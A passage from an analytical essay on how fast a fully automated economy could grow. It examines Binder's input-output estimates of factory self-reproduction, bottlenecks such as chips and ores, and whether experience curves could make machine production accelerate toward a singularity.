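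However, many such tasks have little to do with making machines. Binder measures growth by physical output and argues that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast factories multiply. He accepts that human services would become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Physical output could therefore grow explosively while total output, measured by what people pay for, rises much more slowly. Binder and the economists disagree partly because they mean different kinds of output. But making factories includes rewiring buildings, and a few tasks like that would be enough to hold physical output back.

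The second part of Binder's argument is that faster growth leaves less time to remove the remaining bottlenecks. Growing twentyfold takes a little over four doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would have a little over four years to automate the last tasks. If it doubled every month, it would have less than five months. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years.

The last tasks left to people remain because they are hard to automate, even though high wages would give firms a strong reason to automate them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar problem in a model of AI research. AI systems can improve rapidly at the tasks they already do, but if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

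In his reply, Binder argues convincingly that a few unautomated tasks needn't prevent a large expansion of industry if workers can retrain. He is much less convincing about growth beyond that expansion, because he gives no evidence for how long the last tasks would take to automate.

### How to measure the weak links

Better estimates of σ would have to come from individual tasks. Suppose AI halves the price of a task that makes up a small part of a firm's costs, such as translating its manuals. If σ is 0.3, the firm will use about 23% more translation and spend 38% less on it. If σ is 1, it will use twice as much and spend the same. AI is now making many tasks cheaper at different times, so economists could compare such cases.

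They could also track spending, which should shift towards tasks that machines can't do if tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti's figures show such a shift. In 1950, people did 67% of the tasks in American private business and received 65% of the income. In 2023, they did only 19% of the tasks but still received 58% of the income, so the average share of income per task done by people had roughly tripled. This fits an elasticity of substitution well below one, though ChatGPT may have listed too many small tasks that machines do and too few large ones that people do.

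Labour's total share of income is a less reliable guide. It rises when machines get cheaper at the tasks they already do, but falls when they take over new ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they gather data. In that model the second effect is stronger, so capital's share rises even though tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A falling labour share would therefore not refute the weak-link view.

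Tracking spending on a fixed list of tasks that people do today would be more informative. If these tasks take a growing share of spending for decades as AI takes over the others, weak links are holding growth back, as Jones and Tonetti expect. If machines take them over within a few years after they become expensive, Binder is probably right that such bottlenecks are temporary.

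## How fast machines could multiply without new knowledge

If machines come to do every task, an economy can manufacture its workforce. Today an extra factory is of little use unless people are free to work in it. Binder argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of what they reinvest only replaces worn-out equipment. If robots and computers did the work, they could be built along with each new factory, and reinvesting far more would be worthwhile. Growth would then be limited by how fast the machines and factories could reproduce themselves.

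Binder estimates how fast machines could multiply using the production methods American industry already has. He assumes that AI and robots can do all the work and that nobody improves anything else. Automating the work would take new knowledge, but after that the economy he models only makes copies. The estimate is therefore a good guide to how much growth copying alone could produce.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

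Von Neumann's model can be used to find the mix of production processes that lets an economy grow fastest. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains that each process delivers its output one period after it uses its inputs, so production can't use more of any good than the economy made in the previous period. A machine that has been used for a period also counts as an output, as a slightly more worn machine.

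The same calculation gives an interest rate. Von Neumann looked for prices and the lowest interest rate at which no process makes a profit. If the economy doesn't split into parts that can grow separately, this rate equals the highest possible growth rate. An economy that can at most double every year would then have an interest rate of 100% a year, so a payment due in a year would be worth half as much as the same payment today.

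In a small example, two industries, steelworks and machine builders, use the same kind of machine and need no workers. Each year, a machine at the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel, a machine at the builders turns 20 tonnes of steel into two new machines, and a tenth of all machines wear out. The table shows what 100 machines can do.

| At the steelworks | At the builders | Steel made | New machines | Growth after wear |
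|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 400 tonnes | 40 | 30% |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 tonnes | 100 | 90% |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 tonnes | 40 | 30% |

In the first row most of the builders' machines stand idle for lack of steel, and in the last row most of the steel goes unused. An even split is best because each new machine takes half a machine-year of steelmaking and half a machine-year of building. The highest growth rate is

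1 / (0.5 + 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.9 a year

If builders needed no machine time at all, the sum in brackets would fall to 0.5 and the growth rate would rise to 1.9. Even unlimited improvement in one industry would only about double the growth rate, because the economy would still have to make the steel.

### From purchase records to a growth rate

Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other. According to Binder, Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That is encouraging, but five years of ordinary growth changes an economy much less than full automation would.

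If nobody consumes anything, output has three uses. Industries use some of it up as inputs, some replaces worn-out capital, and the rest is new capital. For an economy where everything grows at the rate g,

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. The table A gives the inputs used up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and K the capital that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The self-reproduction rate is the only value of g that allows every industry to have a positive output. In the steel example, K contains two numbers: a twentieth of a machine for each tonne of steel made per year, and half a machine for each new machine made per year. The equation again gives a rate of 0.9.

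Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* solves this equation for 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power companies to the capital that industries need, which raises the total from $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. The purchase records are detailed, but capital figures exist for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder assigns each industry its group's average.

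Binder then replaces the workers with machines. In his central case, a humanoid robot costs $30,000, works nearly all the time and does the work of about four employees. Its control system runs in a data centre. He uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. That estimate implies that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, can replace about 130 workers.

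The table gives the resulting annual growth rates for different levels of factory use. The rates compound continuously, so 0.79 means that output multiplies by 2.2 in a year.

| How factories run | Labour costs nothing | Central costs | Ten times the central costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Day and night, with normal stops | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
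| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Binder's central rate is 0.788 a year, a doubling time of ten and a half months. The rate of 1.15 a year in his comparison of energy sources is for the leaner version, which excludes the capital that serves human workers.

Running factories for longer has a large effect because the same equipment produces more. Binder assumes that wear depends on age, though machines with moving parts wear out faster when they are used more heavily. If all wear rose with output, the rates would be 2.5 percentage points lower for running day and night and about nine points lower for running every hour of the week.

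At this economy's top speed, machinery makes up 17% of output, up from 1.1% today, and construction makes up almost 20%, up from under 5%. Robots and data centres together account for less than 2%. Coarser data for other rich countries give broadly similar results. If labour costs nothing and factories run as they do today, Germany could grow at 0.39 a year, Japan at 0.50 and France at 0.68, compared with 0.54 for the United States on the same data.

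### What replacing workers could cost

Binder's revised tables show that a tenfold increase in the cost of the robots and chips that replace workers would slow growth considerably, though it would still be extraordinarily fast. With factories running day and night, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from ten and a half months to eighteen. Binder wrote in his August 2026 essay, however, that such an increase would not affect growth significantly.

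Even a tenfold increase in costs may be too optimistic, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power of a brain spans four orders of magnitude, and the true figure could be far more than ten times the central one. Costs at the central estimate add about a month to the time the economy takes to reproduce itself, and costs ten times higher add about a year. If that pattern holds, a hundredfold increase in the costs of both robots and computing would add about ten years and leave growth of only 9% a year.

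Binder, who comments on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, accepts that computing that is a thousand times as expensive could be a strong drag on growth. He doesn't expect the drag to last, because the cost of running AI systems keeps falling. That is reasonable, but falling costs are technical progress, which the calculation is supposed to exclude.

### Ores, fuel, delays and consumption

The central rate leaves out several things that would slow a real economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds them one at a time.

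| Each row includes those above it | Day and night, with normal stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Central cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mines and wells need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Equipment waits one month, buildings six | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Metals are a minor problem at first. Most of the metal a fast-growing economy needs is iron, which is abundant, but copper is scarcer. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of machines and buildings means mining as much again, about 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that typical ore would then fall from 0.5% copper to 0.37%, and that mines would need about 40% more capital for each tonne. In an economy ten times today's size, the ore would contain about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains,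 and extracting it could take at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, since an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much.

Oil runs out much sooner. Doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the 1,500 billion barrels left, and a fivefold increase would take more than remains. Binder doubles mining capital to account for both poorer ores and a switch to other energy sources, but this looks too small to cover both. He separately estimates that an all-electric economy could grow at a rate of 0.45 a year with solar panels and four-hour batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power, both at projected 2030 costs. Those rates imply a doubling time of about a year and a half, before any delays. In the essay he accepts that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one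 to double.

Delays cost more the faster an economy grows. Suppose that a unit of capital produces B units of new capital a year, and that each unit waits τ years before anyone can use it. The capital that enters use today comes from output made τ years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ). The growth rate therefore satisfies

g = B · e^(−gτ)

| B | No delay | Three months | Two years |
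|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.19 | 0.54 |

Doubling the productivity of capital raises growth by about three-quarters with a three-month delay, but by less than half with a two-year delay. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this model to explain why waiting, rather than production, becomes the main limit when production is very efficient. Delay also slows growth in the steel example, from 146% a year to 65% if neither steel nor machines can be used until the following year, as in von Neumann's version.

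Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The average delay between a material's arrival and the building's completion is only about half the construction time, because some materials arrive near the end. Binder's six-month delay for buildings therefore means about a year of construction, which ordinary builders can achieve today. If the average delay for buildings were two years, with equipment ready in about five weeks, his central rate of 0.79 would fall to 0.48.

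How much people would consume is harder to predict. The last row of the table comes from a standard model in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later, and its figures deserve little weight. If people reinvest half of output, growth is about half the maximum. Competition could push reinvestment higher. If two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has more than twice the industry of the second after two years.

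Together, these corrections lengthen the doubling time from ten months to between one and three years, but growth is still far above 2%.

### Why growth speeds up along the way

An economy's growth rate rises gradually from 2% toward its maximum. For example, an economy might start with 99 units of ordinary output growing at 2% a year and one unit of output from self-building factories growing at 70%, with both continuous rates staying constant.

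| Year | Total output | Share from self-building factories | Growth rate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 113 | 7% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 143 | 23% | 18% |
| 7 | 248 | 54% | 39% |
| 10 | 1,218 | 90% | 63% |
| 15 | 36,449 | 99.6% | 69.8% |

If w is the share from self-building factories, total growth is 0.02 + 0.68w, so it never exceeds 70% a year. The share rises at 0.68w(1 − w) a year, which is slow when w is near 0 or 1 and fastest when w is one half. Growth therefore accelerates most just before year seven, when the growth rate rises by almost twelve percentage points a year.

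For the first seven years, this is easy to mistake for hyperbolic growth. Between years three and seven, total output a little more than doubles while its growth rate rises more than fivefold. Someone who fitted a power law to those two points would predict infinite output about fourteen months later, but the growth rate at that date would be about 51% a year and already levelling off. A sharply rising growth rate is therefore weak evidence of a singularity if a new, fast-growing sector's share of total output is still rising.

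Binder has also simulated the change with 71 interdependent industries. In the simulation, existing industries supply the first robots and factories, and people keep consuming at least as much as they do now. He finds that electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Machinery and metals would double within months because they are a small part of today's economy. Electricity would grow more slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital.

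The pattern is clearest in a version without construction delays, where factories run day and night and everything beyond present consumption goes into growth.

| Electricity supply | Time taken | Average growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 2.4 years | 0.29 |
| Second doubling | 1.4 years | 0.50 |
| Third doubling | 1.1 years | 0.63 |
| At the maximum rate for these 71 industries | 1.0 years | 0.71 |

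With a half-year construction delay and at most half of output reinvested, the first two doublings lengthen to 4.3 and 2.3 years. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output hardly helps, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

So after automation, the growth rate can rise by a factor of ten or more without new ideas, as the economy shifts towards making machines. This is a serious problem for the claim that all acceleration needs accumulating knowledge, but not for the claim that lasting acceleration does, since the rate stops rising once the shift is complete. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Davidson and Hadshar, reaches the same conclusion about robots with fixed technology, and tentatively puts their doubling time at around a year.

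### When a self-building system can't make every part

Von Neumann's model requires that some process makes every good that production uses. Engineers who study self-replicating machines call this closure. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, ask whether a factory's output equals or exceeds its own components and inputs. If it doesn't, the factory can't reproduce without outside help.

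*Are self replicating machines feasible* calls for nearly complete closure in matter, energy and information. A factory with full closure can make all of its own parts and every tool needed to make them. To prove full closure on paper, someone would have to list every part of each machine, down to the screws and springs, and show where each one comes from.

A NASA summer study in 1980 worked through one such design for the Moon. Freitas (1981) describes a factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". The study's published chapter, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), proposes a plant that could use lunar materials to build copies of itself, which could then build more copies. A more recent lunar project by the engineer Alex Ellery is less demanding at first, because Earth might supply the electronics, motors and sensors as "vitamins" while the machines make most of their metal parts themselves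 (Space Settlement Progress, *Self-replicating “living” machines for lunar settlement*).

If factories can't make all their own parts, the supply of even a small missing fraction can limit how fast they multiply. Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make all but 4 tonnes of a copy of itself, and Earth sends 40 tonnes of the remaining parts each year. That is enough for ten new factories a year, however many already exist. If a tenth of the imported parts wear out each year, the number of factories stops rising at 100, because replacements then use up every shipment.

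Making more of the parts locally raises the closure percentage, so a given supply can support more factories, but the growth of that supply still sets the long-run growth rate. If the factory can make 99 tonnes of itself, each shipment supplies four times as many factories, so the limit rises from 100 to 400, which is only two more doublings. With steady shipments, growth still stops at that limit. If shipments grow by 5% a year, the number of factories can't grow faster than 5% a year for long.

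Space can have a similar effect. Freitas and Merkle describe identical factories that build copies next to themselves on a flat surface. The ones in the middle soon have no free sides, so only those at the edge can multiply. The edge's length grows with the square root of the number of factories, which gives the power law with r = 1/2, where each doubling takes longer than the last. Starting at several distant sites delays this slowdown, as does transport that lets factories in the middle supply new ones elsewhere.

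### Whether advanced chips are the missing part

Binder treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything it uses. In effect, he assumes that imported goods need the same inputs and capital as American goods of the same class. That is reasonable for steel or motors, but less so for advanced chips. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, one company, TSMC in Taiwan, made 90% of them in 2024, and new chip factories can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

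Those factories depend on equipment that is also hard to multiply. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, at about $300 million each. The essay also argues that even a perfect analyst of defects would have to run real wafers through the factory and wait for the results, because thousands of manufacturing steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands.

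A reader of Binder's series suggested that chips could therefore be the main obstacle to doubling an automated economy every year, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. djbinder replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories earlier.

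The arithmetic supports him if chip production can expand at all. Suppose chips and chip factories make up 3% of all capital and take an extra three years to become useful. An economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of 0.6 a year would have to build several times as many as it needs now, to meet its needs three years ahead. By the same delay formula, its growth rate would fall only to about 0.54.

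But this works only if more machines, materials and AI labour can produce more chip factories. If ASML's suppliers could expand by no more than 20% a year, and robots couldn't do without the chips, the rest of the economy would eventually have to slow to 20% as well, however small chips' share of its capital. Binder admits that he hasn't investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. This is a real possibility because his capital figures for chips are averages over a broader group of electronics industries. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows extra time for chip factories to start up, which accounts for the delay but not for a limit on how fast their suppliers can grow.

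Older chips offer a way around such a limit. Another reader noted that they don't need ASML's most advanced machines and should be much easier to produce in quantity. They would make computing more expensive, but growth would still be at least 0.46 a year before other delays if the cost of computing rose tenfold. That is the rate in Binder's tenfold case, which makes robots ten times as expensive too. On current evidence, advanced chips are more likely to slow the expansion than to stop it, though nobody has yet worked out how fast their supply chain could grow with unlimited labour.

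### What is assumed and what factories could test

The most important assumption is that AI and robots can do all the work. Input-output tables provide no evidence for this, since they describe factories that people run. Binder acknowledges that current AI systems are not close to doing all the work. He argues that anyone who predicts slow growth is in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology, not economics. This describes the disagreement fairly but doesn't settle whether full automation will happen. A forum user who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder commented that his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

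The calculation also assumes that new plants would perform as well as today's average plant, even though machinery would have to grow from about 1% of output to 17%. The new plants would also need sites and permits. Part 3 removes all time spent on regulation, which might be the hardest delay to remove in practice.

Companies could test several of these assumptions before full automation. A robot maker that uses its own robots could report how much of a new production line it builds itself, how long the line takes to start working, and how many hours a week it runs. A carmaker that moves a factory from two shifts to continuous running could check whether wear rises with output. Chipmakers could measure how much faster their suppliers' deliveries of critical equipment grow when orders double.

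The most useful thing to measure would be the human work needed per unit of new capacity, including work at suppliers. A factory with no staff on its floor can still depend on thousands of people who make its motors, repair its robots and build its extensions. Halving the hours per unit across the whole supply chain would let a fixed workforce support only twice as much construction. But if those hours keep falling towards zero, the workforce stops limiting growth, and Binder's rates become a reasonable guide to what the machines could do.

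## Whether machine production speeds up as it expands

Binder's automated economy settles at a constant growth rate because copying a machine never gets cheaper or quicker. Davidson and Hadshar expect copying to improve as the stock of machines grows. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, they try to estimate how fast it will improve.

Davidson and Hadshar picture three stages. First, AI systems monitor human workers through cameras and other sensors and tell them what to do. They guess that better-run firms, more productive workers and more people in manual jobs would together give a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and multiply, at first doubling about once a year. In the last stage, the machines become microscopic, because smaller objects take less time to build.

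### From cheaper robots to faster growth

If a robot takes half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the robots' growth rate doubles. So the question is how often production has to double before the cost halves. Economists read this off an experience curve, the observed fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production. Many of these curves roughly follow a power law, known as Wright's law:

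unit cost = a · Xᵇ

*Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) gives the cost per unit as aXᵇ, where X is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first unit, and b is negative. Each doubling of X therefore cuts the cost by a share 1 − 2ᵇ. If b is −1/3, each doubling cuts the cost by 21%, and three doublings halve it.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures for other industries. The third column below follows from the second.

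| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Units made |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Units made |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Units made |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Units made |
| Farming | 2–10 | 7–29% | Research |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% | Research |

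They set chips aside as a famous outlier and conclude that robots will probably double one to five times before their growth rate doubles.

In the middle case of three, the growth rate rises as the cube root of the number of robots, which is the power law with r = 4/3. If the robots double once a year at first, the singularity comes after 3/ln 2 years, or about 4.3 years.

| Robots, compared with the start | Time since the start | Doubling time at that point |
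|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 months |
| 8 times | 2.2 years | 6 months |
| 64 times | 3.2 years | 3 months |
| 512 times | 3.8 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 4,096 times | 4.1 years | 3.3 weeks |
| 17,600 times | 4.2 years | 2 weeks |

If the doubling time can't fall below two weeks, the robots reach that minimum after about fourteen doublings and grow exponentially from then on. There is then no singularity, as Ord's theorem on generation times implies. Growth is still very fast, since a stock that doubles every two weeks grows by a factor of 67 million in a year.

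The singularity would come after 1.4 years with one doubling instead of three, after 7.2 years with five, and after only 14 years even with ten. Copying alone makes r equal to 1, so any continued learning pushes it above 1, whereas software that improves itself has to get all of its acceleration from better ideas. This may be the best reason to think that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, a claim that Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

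The calculation also assumes that copying a machine gets faster as it gets cheaper. *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2021) defines Wright's law for speed of production as well as for cost, but the figures in the table are for cost or productivity. If costs fell as in the middle case but every new machine still had to wait three months before starting work, the doubling time would be about seven weeks at the point where the table gives two weeks.

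### Where the middle case comes from

The figure of three for the whole economy is based on cumulative research spending, not production. It comes from the same work by Bloom and colleagues that Erdil and Besiroglu used for their return to research of 0.32. Davidson and Hadshar apply it to robots by assuming that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. They think this is roughly reasonable, because twice as many robots provide twice as much opportunity to gather data and run experiments. But the middle case, with its singularity after 4.3 years, then requires research to grow as fast as the factories do, which makes it a version of the view that accelerating growth needs accumulating knowledge.

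The starting point matters even more. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each. That is a billionfold increase, or about thirty doublings. In the middle case, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few hours before the robots reached that energy limit. It would fall to a few days even if each halving took five doublings.

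Unlike robots, however, steel, cable and machine tools are not new products. The same 5% of sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts, or about 550 times the power the world uses now. If these industries' energy use grows in step with their output, they can double only about nine times before reaching that limit. On the same curve, nine doublings would shorten the doubling time from a year to about six weeks, which is still extremely fast but much longer than a few hours.

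Davidson and Hadshar warn that some other type of equipment could have a worse experience curve and hold everything back. Equipment with an equally good curve could do the same if it has a longer production history. Robots also matter less than the rest of the equipment. In Binder's tables, making robots and computing completely free would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year.

### What could make copying faster

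Learning is one of several ways to copy machines faster, and some of the others need no new knowledge at all.

| Source of speed-up | New designs needed | What a growing stock adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from production | Many small changes | Further gains with each new machine |
| Larger plants and longer production runs | Few | Gains until plants reach the best size |
| Older methods that need less equipment | None | Nothing |
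| Cheaper, short-lived equipment | New versions of many parts | Nothing |
| Smaller machines | New designs at each size | Gains only if growth pays for research |

Arrow (1971), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, treated knowledge as a by-product of investment, so nobody has to pay for research separately. People learn by building and using new machines, and he therefore measured experience by the total number of machines ever built. In *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’*, his 1997 book on the paper, Robert Solow distinguishes this steady improvement from innovations, which arrive at random and cut the labour needed in a single jump. Arrow's kind of learning could accelerate growth without laboratories, but it would still do so by accumulating knowledge, so it supports the knowledge view.

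In Arrow's model, a newer machine needs less labour than an older one but produces no more. Where robots already do the work cheaply, saving labour hardly raises the growth rate of self-building machines. Learning to use less equipment and material would raise it, but the first experience curve, which the engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936, suggests that material savings may come slowly. Labour per aeroplane fell by about 20% with each doubling of output, but *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) points out that raw material costs fell by only about 5%, perhaps because they were already close to a floor. At 5%, halving the cost takes almost fourteen doublings, and nine doublings would raise the growth rate by less than 60%.

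American industry as a whole shows much the same pattern. Binder used older input-output tables to calculate how fast the economy could have reproduced itself if labour had been free, and found that the rate has more than halved since 1947. Seventy years of research and experience made workers far more productive, but mostly by giving them more and better machines, which now have to be copied too. This is serious evidence against the idea that copying speeds up automatically as production accumulates. It isn't decisive, because firms were trying to save expensive labour. In an automated economy they would try to save equipment instead, though nobody knows how fast they would learn to do that.

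Larger production runs can lower costs with less invention. Binder thinks a humanoid robot should cost tens of thousands of dollars at the volumes carmakers reach, because its parts are similar to a car's. His growth rates don't include these savings. But a carmaker already knows how to run a line at that scale, and most of the industries that supply it are already large, so they have less to gain from higher volume.

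### Choosing among methods that already exist

In the third part of his series, Binder models an automated economy that uses the cheapest method from American tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. A 1947 steel mill needed perhaps fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it needed less machinery per tonne, so it is the better choice when robot labour is cheap.

Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare with those of at least some earlier years. An industry that uses a given year's method must use all of it, so an aluminium smelter using the 1972 method also uses the construction methods and law firms of 1972. The robots and computers are those of 2017.

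| Methods available | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 only | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| 2017, plus older methods for the most comparable goods | 1.12 | 7.4 months |
| All comparable goods, with better-run plants and short-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 months |

All of these rates leave out capital that serves human workers. They assume round-the-clock production and the shortest delays that builders have achieved. The second row is the most reliable because it compares goods in physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours. Old methods raise the growth rate in that row by about a quarter.

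So production can grow a good deal faster without any new technology. But this gain comes from changed prices, and an economy that has already switched to the best known methods can't gain from switching again. When Binder added tables for three more years, the program used almost nothing from them.

Short-lived equipment works similarly. Suppose one machine can make 0.8 of a machine a year and 5% of machines wear out annually. A flimsier version costs half as much but wears out four times as fast. Using it raises the maximum growth rate from 0.75 to 1.4 a year, because output per unit of capital doubles to 1.6 while wear rises only to 0.2.

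Firms build sturdy machines today because interest rates are low. The yearly cost of equipment per unit of output is interest plus wear, divided by output per unit of capital. At 5% interest, the sturdy machine costs 0.125 per unit of output and the flimsy one 0.156. At 75% interest, which the sturdy machines' own growth rate would imply, the costs are 1.00 and 0.59. Faster growth then makes even flimsier machines worthwhile, which speeds up growth again. This is a kind of feedback, but it depends on the growth rate, not the size of the capital stock. It is also limited by engineering, since foundations still have to carry their load and cables their current. Binder took his limits for each kind of equipment from the engineering judgement of the AI model Claude, not from measurements, so this part of his estimate is shaky. His minimal solar design takes the idea of flimsier equipment much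 further.

Making machines smaller could have a larger effect. A tool moving at the same speed crosses a part half as long in half the time. A machine shrunk to half its length has an eighth of the mass, so if it finishes each job in half the time, it processes twice as much material for its weight. Shrinking it tenfold would in principle make copying ten times as fast. Some processes work less well at small sizes. A small furnace, for instance, loses heat faster for its size. Shrinking a whole industry would also mean redesigning nearly everything in it. Engineers would have to repeat much of that work at the next size down, so growth would speed up production this way only if it paid for the redesign.

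### Molecules that help to copy one another

Growth can also accelerate when nothing is learned and nothing is redesigned. In the 1970s the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster described what they called a hypercycle, a ring of self-copying molecules in which each kind helps the next to copy itself. A molecule makes a copy when it meets its helper. If the concentration of every kind doubles, each molecule meets its helper twice as often, so there are twice as many molecules copying at twice the rate:

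dx/dt = kx²

This is the power law with r equal to 2, although no molecule is any better than its ancestors.

Two identical test tubes produce exactly twice as much as one, as the replication argument predicts. But the argument doesn't apply when molecules multiply in a fixed volume, because they become more crowded. This crowding accelerates growth only while the molecules spend most of their time waiting for a helper. Once helpers are always at hand, copying takes up the time instead, and growth becomes exponential.

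An industrial version might be a region where building a machine takes one month of work and eleven months of waiting for specialised equipment that is busy or far away. If each doubling of the number of machines halves the wait, the total falls from 12 months to 6.5 after one doubling, 3.75 after two and 1.7 after four, but never below one month. A remote site with a single repair robot might well speed up like this. An established industrial region has much less to gain because its suppliers are already close. The hypercycle is a counterexample to the claim that all acceleration needs knowledge, but industry probably has only a brief and weak equivalent.

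### Whether experience causes costs to fall

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) sets out the usual reasoning behind experience curves, which is that production brings experience, experience leads to improvements, and improvements lower costs. But the same curve can appear even if production has no effect on costs. Suppose research elsewhere lowers costs by 5% a year while cumulative production happens to grow by 15% a year. Cost then falls as the 5/15 power of cumulative production, so three doublings of production seem to halve it.

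The two explanations predict the same costs while both trends continue. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that cumulative production usually follows a fairly smooth exponential, which makes the effect of experience hard to distinguish from that of time. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites William Nordhaus as showing that this is a fundamental statistical problem, so more data of the same kind won't solve it.

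The explanations give different predictions for self-building machines. If output began to double every year, costs in the example would halve every three years under the production explanation, but still only every fourteen years under the time explanation. All of the acceleration in Davidson and Hadshar's model depends on which explanation is right.

The best evidence comes from American military production in the Second World War. Output jumped because the armed forces needed weapons for the war, not because weapons had become cheap, and it no longer rose in step with time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) analyses a very large dataset from this period and finds that experience and outside progress both lowered costs, in roughly similar proportions.

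Production seems to lower costs, but by less than a simple curve suggests. If experience accounts for half of the fall, halving costs takes six doublings of production instead of three, and nine doublings of old industries would cut the doubling time from a year to about four months instead of six weeks. Outside progress would shorten it further, at a pace that doesn't depend on production. In peacetime, when output grows more slowly, experience may account for even less than half of the fall.

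A firm that sells more can also spend more on research, and *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that a learning curve with production as its only variable includes all the gains from research in the gains from production. Jovanovic (1995) adds that much apparent learning is really costly investment at the start of a new process, such as training the workforce. One of the first studies of learning followed telegraph operators, who became four or five times as productive after ten months of practice. Robots could share a skill as soon as one of them had it, so an automated factory would get the gains from training almost immediately and have less left to learn.

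### How long the curves last

Fourteen doublings is a long way to extend a trend. Different parts of a cost also fall at different speeds. Suppose four-fifths of the cost of copying a machine halves with every three doublings and the other fifth never changes. Nine doublings then raise the growth rate 3.3 times, instead of the eight times they would if the whole cost fell that fast. No amount of production can raise it more than fivefold.

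Something like this happened to coal power in the United States. The cost of building a plant fell from the start of the twentieth century until about 1970, then rose for two decades, even though the industry kept gaining experience. The price of coal fluctuated with no long-run trend, and *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* concludes that this price sets a floor under the cost of electricity from coal. In a growing machine economy, poorer ores would also raise some costs.

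Experience can also be lost. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard studied production of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner and found that costs did not always fall as the total number built rose, because the firm's experience faded over time and only some of it carried over from one version of the aircraft to the next. Fading should matter less when output doubles every year, because most experience is then recent, and machines can keep better records than people. The partial carryover between versions is more worrying, because an economy that keeps switching to smaller or flimsier equipment would repeatedly lose part of what it had learned.

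The low end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, one or two doublings, therefore looks too optimistic for industry as a whole. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* reports that exponents below 0.5 seem ubiquitous, which means costs usually take more than two doublings to halve. Five or more doublings seems a better guess for anything that depends on heavy equipment, at least until engineers seriously try to save capital instead of labour.

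### What living things establish about the floor

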